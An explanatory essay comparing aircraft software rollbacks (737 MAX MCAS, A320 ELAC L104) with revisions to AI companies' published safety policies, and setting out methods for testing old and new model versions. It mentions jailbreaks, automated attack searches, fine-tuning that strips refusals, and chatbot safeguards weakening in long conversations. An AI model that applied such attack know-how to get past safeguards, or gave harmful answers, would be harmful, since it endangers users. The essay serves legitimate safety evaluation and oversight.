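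That same week, another Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", but the software had no such safeguard, and it did not shut down immediately in either crash.

### The sensor-disagreement alert

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. Boeing intended the pilots' main display to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors gave different readings. In its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020) explains that the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. It therefore did not work on most aircraft.

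The alert could have helped pilots understand why they were getting several confusing warnings at once and prompted mechanics to check a sensor after an earlier flight, though it would not have stopped MCAS. An investigator comparing specifications would have counted it as present on every MAX, because Boeing meant it to be standard. Only a test on an aircraft without the optional indicator would have exposed the fault. A tester could do this simply by feeding the two sensors different angles and checking whether the message appears.

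### The crashes and the repair

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. A workshop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors during an earlier repair. MCAS used that sensor's readings and pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, again after MCAS acted on a false angle reading. Boeing had first designed MCAS for a kind of hard manoeuvre that neither aircraft was performing. The original G-force condition would probably have kept MCAS inactive on both flights, though nobody appears to have published a simulation confirming this.

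Much of the danger came from MCAS activating repeatedly. When a pilot used the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, it moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, regardless of its current position. Because the limit of 2.5 degrees applied only to each activation, the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

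The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and published its review of the repaired design on 18 November 2020. Boeing changed the software to use both angle sensors and to keep MCAS from acting when they disagree, even though the disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the aircraft reaches a high angle, capped the total movement it could command, and made the disagreement alert work on every MAX.

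While reviewing the safety analysis of the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found another weakness: in an extremely rare failure, the flight control computer could move the stabilizer wrongly, and safety would depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down such commands. Restoring a comparison of the sensors would not have addressed this failure, because it could happen while the sensors were working perfectly.

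### The A320 event of 30 October 2025

The nose of JetBlue flight 1230 suddenly dropped while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancun to Newark. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers move the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft.

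Airbus sent airlines an alert 29 days later. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) attributed the problem to ELAC B computers running software version L104. Exposure to solar flares could make these computers move the elevators without a command and, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure. Neither earlier software on the same computer nor a newer type of computer had the problem. Airbus told operators to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day.

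AeroMorning, a French aviation outlet, reported that over 6,000 aircraft were affected. About 545 were on the US register, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025). Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. Mechanics could load the old software into many of the computers. They replaced the whole unit where the aircraft or the computer did not allow this.

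### Bit flips, copies and voting

Computers store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A high-energy particle from space or the sun can hit a chip and flip one of these bits. Engineers call this a single event upset. The chip is undamaged, but the number is wrong. In eight bits, the number 5 is 00000101. If a particle flips the second bit from the left, the computer reads 01000101, which is 69. If the number is a command to the elevators, they could move suddenly and by a large amount.

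Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the main international standard for airborne software, describes the usual defences against flipped bits in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Airliners often use memory that detects and corrects these errors, but this does not protect numbers while the processor is holding them. Designers therefore rely mainly on redundancy. Three separate channels can do the same calculation and a voter can take the majority answer, so a single corrupted channel is outvoted.

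If each of three channels is wrong with probability *p* at a given moment, and the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* of one in 100,000, that is about three in ten billion. The calculation does not hold if the same software error affects all three channels, because voting cannot catch this kind of common-cause failure.

Software can apply the same idea within one computer. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues stored every critical value three times, with one copy inverted so that each 0 became a 1 and each 1 a 0. To check a value, the program would turn the inverted copy back and compare all three. If they read 5, 69 and 5, it would keep 5 and overwrite the damaged copy. A later version could be less protected if a programmer added a new critical value and stored it only once. A list of the software's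 safeguards would look unchanged, because every old check would still be there.

### What investigators have found about L104

No published finding shows that Airbus or Thales, which makes the computers, removed a safeguard in L104. EASA describes the problem on its website as a "susceptibility introduced by a software update", which establishes that the later version was worse in this respect, but not why. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is more cautious in its preliminary report, reproduced in the unofficial archive NTSB Reports (2025). It wrote that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB had also sent other components from the aircraft to their makers for testing.

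The newest official account, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued on 8 July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 for these aircraft but now lets airlines install later unaffected versions as well as L103+. As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have published a final report.

Daniels suspects, though he says he is guessing, that L104 added a function that the other channel or channels did not cross-check, and that the function's software protection was too weak, perhaps because the software did not keep three copies of critical data. He is surprised that an upset came so soon after the release, and infers that bit flips are fairly common but that most aircraft software copes with them. If he is right, L104 was less protected than L103+ even though nobody had removed a safeguard. His explanation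 is plausible, and he has built such systems, but he had no access to the code. The public facts are equally consistent with the deletion of an existing check or a change in how long data stayed in an unprotected part of the processor.

Some passengers doubt that radiation was involved. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports a lawsuit alleging that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch during computer switchovers. The plaintiffs note that the French BEA's notice mentions a switchover but not solar radiation. The omission is weak evidence, because the BEA was relaying preliminary information from the US authorities weeks before Airbus announced its finding. The two explanations may also be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could cause control to switch to the other.

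### What going back can cost

L104 appears to have included a safety improvement. Airbus's alert labels it as supporting Safety Beyond Standard, a programme that adds protections the rules do not require. Airbus's *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a catalogue for airlines, listed L104 under enhanced flight envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. Airbus's *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026), the February edition, no longer lists it under that heading.

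Under the same heading, Airbus describes an enhancement that limits how far pilots can raise the nose after certain failures have switched off the normal protections. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that A320s without it have no protection against excessive nose-up commands after such failures. L104 may well have supplied this limit, although Airbus does not connect the two directly. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 20% of the A320 fleet had the limit in February, after the return to L103+, so some aircraft must get it from another version or another type of computer.

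If the inference is right, the remedy removed a safety layer from some aircraft. The trade was still sensible, because the layer mattered only after other failures, while L104 could move the elevators on an ordinary flight. The removal was also done openly. Airbus said in its alert that it would amend the flight documentation to match, and EASA's July directive requires changes to the flight manual. MAX pilots received no such notice when MCAS changed.

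### Rollback as evidence

Going back to an old version can also help engineers locate a fault. If the problem disappears when only the software changes, the cause is probably a difference between the two versions, so engineers can focus on a limited set of changes. However, they cannot tell from the rollback alone whether the newer version removed a check or added a function that never had one, because going back reverses both changes.

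A period without further upsets is only limited evidence that returning to L103+ worked. Suppose L104 caused one such upset in every million flights. If returning to L103+ had no effect, the chance of seeing no further upsets would still be 37% over a million flights and about 5% over three million. At four flights a day each, 6,000 aircraft would complete three million flights in about four months. But the assumed rate rests on a single known event, and solar activity varies, so a few months without upsets might only reflect low solar activity.

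Engineers can answer the question faster in a laboratory by running both versions on the same computer, flipping the same bits in each, and counting how often a wrong command reaches the elevators. They need a working copy of the old version and the hardware it ran on. Airbus may have run a similar test before it declared the earlier software unaffected, but it has not published the method or the results.

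### Tracking protection from one version to the next

Boeing could have caught the loss on the MAX by tracing each requirement and the reason for it across revisions. An entry for the G-force condition might have read, "MCAS acts only in high-G manoeuvres; this also prevents activation by one false angle reading." Anyone deleting the condition would then have had to say what else would prevent that activation. Boeing had written requirements that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's control of the aircraft. The House committee concluded that the final design violated both, so written requirements also need to be tested again after every revision.

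The hazard analysis also has to be repeated when a function is allowed to do more. Boeing's analysis did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require redundant sensors, and its engineers expected pilots to respond in about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in a July 2015 design document, when the limit was still 0.6 degrees. It had good reason to reassess the hazard when it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speed. Boeing kept the ten-second result in later revisions of the document but, according to the committee, never shared it with the FAA.

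Keeping the old version available makes it much easier to recover from a bad update. Airlines could return to L103+ in hours because Airbus still had approved software, part numbers and installation instructions for it. Boeing had no comparable version to return to. The first MCAS design had never flown with passengers, and restoring it would have brought back the poor low-speed handling that prompted the redesign. The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months while Boeing built a version that the FAA would accept.

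## Comparing a company's safety policies clause by clause

Outsiders could not have traced the condition that once kept MCAS inactive, because Boeing's specifications were private. Frontier safety policies are easier to follow because AI companies publish them, but the companies revise them often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. A company can drop a promise in a revision and leave no sign of it in the new text. To find the missing promise, someone has to compare the two versions and check what happened to each obligation in the old one.

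### How to compare two versions

1. Save each version as a file, with the date and a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any character changes.
2. Split the text into single obligations. For each, record who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty and what exceptions apply, including any in footnotes.
3. Match each old obligation to the new text by subject, since the wording may have changed completely. If nothing matches, search the company's other documents.
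4. Mark the obligation as kept, moved, narrowed, made conditional or dropped.
5. Check whether the company disclosed the change, and where. A changelog and a web page may give different accounts of the same revision.
6. Ask the company about anything it has not explained, and keep the answer with its date.

Checksums help because version numbers are not always unique. Two PDFs of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are labeled "Version 2.1" and have the same effective date, but one has about 120 fewer characters. The difference may be only formatting, but someone who recorded only the version number would not know to check.

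Splitting a policy into clauses matters because one sentence can contain several promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its safety procedures fell behind. Pausing scaling means the company stops building more capable models, while delaying deployment only postpones their release. If a later version of the policy promised only the delay, a reader who had recorded the sentence as one promise might mark it as kept.

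Software that highlights differences between two texts works well for small revisions but helps little with a full rewrite, where almost every line has changed. Some companies publish a redline, a copy with the edits marked. In May 2026, Anthropic's page of past versions linked redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.1 or 3.0, the two versions that dropped the promises discussed below.

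### Five clauses from Anthropic's policy

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 would apply to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write its tests before training any ASL-3 model, so that rules for the next model would always exist.

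The table tracks that promise and four others through later versions. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 31 March 2025. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's website still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

| Earlier clause | Later clause | Mark | Where Anthropic disclosed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model (1.0) | Reconsider all capability thresholds when upgrading safeguards (2.1) | Dropped, with a looser promise in its place | The PDF's changelog, but not the web page's summary |
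| Pause scaling and/or delay deployment if safeguards are not ready (1.0) | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards (3.4) | Made conditional | A public announcement |
| ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state (2.1) | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (2.2) | Narrowed | Both the changelog and the web page |
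| Notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection (2.1) | No matching sentence (3.4) | Dropped or moved | Not itemised in the changelog |
| No non-disparagement terms that stop staff raising safety concerns (2.1) | Same wording (3.4) | Kept | Nothing to disclose |

Of the five, the ASL-4 promise comes closest to having been quietly removed. Anthropic's web page describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise to reconsider its thresholds, but not the older promise it replaced. Anthropic disclosed the removal only in the changelog at the back of the PDF, where it explains that it dropped the older promise because dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels.

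About seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. When a journalist asked about the missing definition of ASL-4, the company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that its current policy did set thresholds for ASL-4. It did, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. But in 2023 Anthropic had promised both thresholds and tests for early warning signs, and the newer policy had only the thresholds, so it would be more exact to mark the commitment as half kept and half dropped.

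The loss was probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already stopped relying on prespecified tests in version 2.0. Such tests are useful because a company cannot adjust them to suit a model it has already built, but Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often. It instead required itself to make a positive case that each model was far from the thresholds.

Anthropic narrowed the insider clause on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first released a model under ASL-3. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards) than through theft by an employee. That may well be right, but the date is still worth recording because a company may also narrow a standard when it finds that it cannot meet the original in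 time.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had encouraged rushed testing, and a three-day delay is minor, but investigators should look for cases where a company loosens a rule it has just broken.

### Clauses that may have moved

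The missing promise to notify the US government could have moved to another document. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that it will deal separately with legal requirements that go beyond the policy. An investigator would have to search Anthropic's other documents and ask the company before concluding that the promise was dropped.

One such document is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before a California law on AI safety took effect. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards. Anthropic's legally binding promises are therefore vague, unlike the detailed but voluntary ones in its scaling policy. A clause that moves between the two documents can gain legal force and lose detail, or the reverse, so an investigator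 should compare its effect as well as its wording.

Small edits to the rules on disclosure are also easy to miss. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to publish a new policy before any changes took effect, but in version 3.4 it promises to publish it "prior to or on its effective date". The earlier clause set no minimum notice, so one day would have satisfied it. Unlike the current clause, though, it guaranteed outsiders at least some chance to object before Anthropic removed a safeguard.

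### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the commitment meant that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ended that general commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the rewrite and explained its reasons, so this was not a quiet removal.

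Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules put Anthropic under heavy pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities in question. When a test result can force a company to stop work while rivals continue, its staff have a strong motive to interpret the result generously. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His argument is good, but it is at least as strong a case against letting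 a company judge its own tests as against promising to pause.

The old promise was also less firm than many readers assumed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Under a footnote in version 2.1, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anyone who logged the pause clause without this footnote would have overestimated how much the clause bound the company.

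The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, replies that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company more reason to loosen its commitments again. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic. This is close to Anthropic's own explanation, but Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the rules that govern them. The disagreement is largely about whether one company's restraint influences the others. If it does, Anthropic gave up some of that influence, but otherwise a pause would have badly hurt the company while protecting few people. Neither side has offered much evidence on this.

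### What remains of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

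Suppose instead that three companies are about to build highly capable models, and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safety cases, so neither promise applies. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would do little good in this situation, though this may also be when the public would most want a company to stop.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. In version 3.4, it says it would strongly consider doing so in cases the policy does not cover. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks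 of AI depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

The pause shows that a company can drop a promise without changing what it does. But the policy sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause, so outsiders have no clause to cite if they think Anthropic has resumed releases too early.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 introduced two substitutes for the old commitments. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify the dangers.

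Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* helps readers compare versions by keeping the old text of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme combined. Anthropic removed this goal from the roadmap on 19 October because it had completed it. Without the archived text, a reader comparing the September and November roadmaps might have reported that Anthropic had dropped the goal.

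Risk Reports could directly expose weakened safeguards. Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes in its protections since the last report and how they affect overall risk. It must also list missed goals and changes to the roadmap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy, including new definitions of two danger thresholds. Investigators can check this account against the changelog.

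These duties provide better information than the old policy did, but Anthropic can report a serious danger without being obliged to stop. It must arrange an outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on policy changes, asks for one.

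In one clause of its current policy, Anthropic comes close to promising not to weaken its safeguards. It undertakes to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first set. Outsiders can judge the August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology safeguards against this standard. The sharp fall in interventions would be consistent with the promise if the classifiers still caught dangerous requests as well as before. However, the baseline is somewhat unclear. If Anthropic improved its classifiers and later weakened them to their original strength, it could claim to have met the specific standard for classifiers, but a critic could cite the broader promise to keep measures "equally or more robust" over time.

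### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported several changes.

| Subject | Earlier framework | April 2025 framework | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of risky models | No release above "medium" risk | May release a "high" risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger | Made conditional |
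| Rivals' behaviour | The limit applied whatever rivals did | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Made conditional |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Assessed before release | Covered by usage rules and monitoring after release | Moved |
| Fine-tuned models | Safety tests required | No longer required, according to Steven Adler | Dropped |

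Moving persuasion from pre-release tests to usage rules changed the safeguard. A test before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching anyone, while usage rules take effect only once people have access to it. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the move was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. If the old tests were unreliable, OpenAI lost little by ending them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was concerned more generally that companies would downgrade particular risks just as their models came close to posing them.

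Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a narrow set of examples. In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI had planned to test both the base models and versions without safeguards that were fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, to find out what a model could do in the worst case.

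Suppose a model gives useful answers to 5 of 100 dangerous questions because it refuses most of the rest, but to 60 after fine-tuning removes the refusals. The second figure is closer to the model's underlying ability, because the first depends heavily on its trained refusals. A company that runs only the first test could conclude that a capable model is safe, and would discover the mistake only if someone stole the weights or got around the refusals.

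OpenAI left this change out of its published list of revisions, so Adler wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall to see the framework updated, and other experts praised its clearer risk categories. His objection is about what OpenAI requires of itself, and the company could still be testing fine-tuned models without promising to. Readers can check for these tests in the system cards for later models.

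### Rules that stay in the text but stop binding

A clause can lose its effect even though a text comparison would mark it as kept. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to xAI, the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding.

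OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Adler and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before release.

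Google's policy calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". It released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had run more. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation a week later, so the group suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If Google ran the extra tests, it may have followed its policy, but outsiders could not check this when the product came out.

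Changing a definition can have the same effect. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what counts as a highly capable model. One of its two tests for this is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress would not meet this test, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue. Its other test, whether models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, would still apply. The clauses about delay did not change, but the revision settled that steady progress alone would not trigger them. A thorough comparison therefore has to trace every defined term to the clauses that use it.

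### Self-harm in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It became evidence in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm before he died. They quote the documents at length, so readers can compare the parents' interpretation with the original wording.

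| Document | Text the Raines quote | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines, 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Help users "feel heard", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI removed the refusal rule to increase engagement |
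| Model Spec, February 2025 | "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm"; do not encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI weakened protection again by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

The allegation about 2022 goes further than the quoted text. A person who writes that they feel suicidal is not clearly asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, so the guidelines may not have required ChatGPT to refuse to talk to that person. The May 2024 text addresses a different subject, which is how to respond to someone in distress. The Raines also acknowledge elsewhere in the complaint that the 2024 document required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources. On that reading, OpenAI kept a refusal rule and added an instruction to stay in the conversation.

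That instruction could still have made the product more dangerous. A flat refusal ends an exchange that might otherwise become harmful, but it may also leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. The Raines argue that ChatGPT could not reliably continue such a conversation without reinforcing what the user said. This is a serious argument about the two rules' combined effect, and it does not require proof that OpenAI deleted either one.

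The Raines reproduce a February 2025 list of disallowed content that does not mention self-harm. To show that OpenAI removed self-harm from the list, they would also need an earlier list that included it. The 2022 guidelines had such a list, but the part of their complaint about these changes quotes no equivalent from May 2024. Comparing the archived May and February texts directly would test the claim. The February version did keep a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, so it would be safer to mark the clause "moved and possibly weakened" than "dropped".

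The complaint also contains claims that comparing documents cannot prove. The Raines allege that OpenAI made the changes to keep users engaged, but proving this would require internal records. They report that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. The timing fits their account, but his use might have risen anyway as his distress grew. A new Model Spec also doesn't prove that ChatGPT changed on the same day, because OpenAI may train a model to follow new instructions earlier, later or only in part. Tests of the model's behaviour before and after the revision would be better evidence.

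In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged in a post on 26 August 2025, the day his parents first sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That weakness could have affected Adam even if OpenAI had never changed its rules.

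### Services that track the changes

Open Terms Archive checks the published terms of generative AI services twice a day and records the changes, so investigators do not have to save every document themselves. It covers only 56 documents from 12 services, so investigators should first confirm that it includes the policy they need. It tracks the English versions of terms that apply in the European Union, which may differ from those elsewhere.

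The collection began on 11 November 2025, too late to capture the ASL-4 promise, OpenAI's April 2025 framework or either of the disputed Model Specs, so investigators need copies of these from the companies or general web archives. It could also miss an edit that a company reversed before the next check. A record of changed words also does not show whether a new definition has narrowed a promise several pages away.

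The Midas Project's Watchtower relies more on human judgement. It tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, so it can catch cases like xAI's, where the policy text stayed the same. Its coverage depends on what the group notices and what companies make public. Some of its findings rest on disputed readings of a policy, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, so each entry is worth checking against the policy itself.

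Neither service can check whether a company's staff follow its policy. Anthropic has promised since version 2.1 of its policy to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept anyone safe. They also work from the current policy, so a company that drops a promise can pass the next review without having kept it.

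## How to test an old and a new model side by side

A company can keep every promise in its safety policy and still release a model that gives dangerous answers more often than the previous version. To check for this, an investigator sends the same prompts to both versions and compares how often each gives a harmful response. Small choices in the test can produce a false difference or hide a real one, so much of the work is designing the test before sending any prompts.

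### Decide what to count before seeing any answers

Before testing, the investigator should write a plan that states one question, such as whether the new version gives harmful answers about self-harm more often than the old one. The plan should also fix the prompts, the definition of a harmful answer, the number of repeats and the statistical test. Without a fixed plan, an investigator who tries five definitions may report the one that shows the biggest difference, perhaps without realising it. Publishing the plan, or a checksum of it, lets others confirm that nothing changed later.

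The definition of a successful attack can change the figures a great deal. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models and at first counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, which gave success rates of 34% to 69%. A revised version of the paper counts only the harmful ones, and the rates fall to between 12% and 34%. The order of the four models did not change, but it might have if one model had tended to give harmless answers to dangerous questions that another refused.

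The choice of prompts can also favour one version. Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against each model generation. These attacks succeeded 12% to 34% of the time on the model they targeted, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. An investigator who reuses jailbreaks that worked on the old model will therefore tend to find the new one much safer, even if it has just as many weaknesses of its own. It is fairer to collect prompts without looking at either model's answers, or to search equally hard for attacks on both.

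Some of the prompts should be harmless. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) examined 1,250 exchanges with two OpenAI models and found 40 in which the answer was more harmful than the prompt, including 32 in which the prompt was entirely safe.

### Run both versions in the same weeks and by the same route

It is better to send each prompt to both versions within an hour or so, in random order, through the same kind of endpoint and with the same settings. If an investigator tests the old version in March and the new one in September, the company may have changed a classifier or a system prompt in between, and the results would mix the effects of that change with those of the new model. Hu and colleagues' main collection has 289 exchanges with GPT-4 and 961 with GPT-5.1, but they rule out a direct comparison because the prompts differ. For a second test, they gave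 the same 600 prompts to six models.

Account monitoring can also distort the results. Someone who sends a thousand harmful requests from one account may trigger restrictions partway through, and whichever version they test last will then look safer. Alternating between the versions spreads the effect evenly across both. Getting the company's permission avoids the problem but also warns it that a test is coming.

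Each prompt needs several runs because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) set it to zero to make its results easier to reproduce. However, if the product runs at a higher temperature, customers will still get answers that the model gives only once in 50 tries, and a test at zero will usually miss them.

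Repeating a prompt adds less information than testing a new one, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If 400 prompts each get five answers, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 667 independent ones. The investigator also has to plan how to combine the repeats, such as by averaging them or by counting a prompt as failed if any of its five answers is harmful. Counting any harmful answer as a failure is closer to what a persistent user would get, and it produces much higher rates: a 2% chance of harm per try becomes almost 10% over five independent tries.

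### Grade without knowing the version

Graders should not know which version produced each answer. The investigator can shuffle the answers together and remove model names, although an experienced grader may still recognise a version by its style.

Most researchers with thousands of answers to grade use another AI model to do it. The grader's weights, instructions and settings have to stay the same from the first answer to the last. If the grader runs on a company's servers, the company could change it during the study, so a downloadable grader is safer, though it may be less capable. A model also shouldn't grade its own answers. Li and colleagues used four AI judges and excluded each from scoring its own runs. Including those scores would have changed the verdict in only 6 of 318 runs, so self-preference was a minor problem in that study.

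Graders' mistakes are a bigger problem. Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the original judge had labelled harmful, and the larger model agreed on only 34. The two judges agreed on refusals 96% of the time, so their disagreements were mainly about harm. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade answers, it found about 48% of the harm that human annotators had labelled, and 77% of the answers it flagged as harmful were false positives. Its overall accuracy was still 93%, because nearly all the answers were safe and it usually labelled them correctly.

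A grader like this can hide a regression even if it has the same error rates on both versions. If it catches 80% of harmful answers but also flags 3% of harmless ones, a doubling of the true harmful-response rate from 2% to 4% raises the measured rate from 4.5% to 6.1%, an increase of only about a third.

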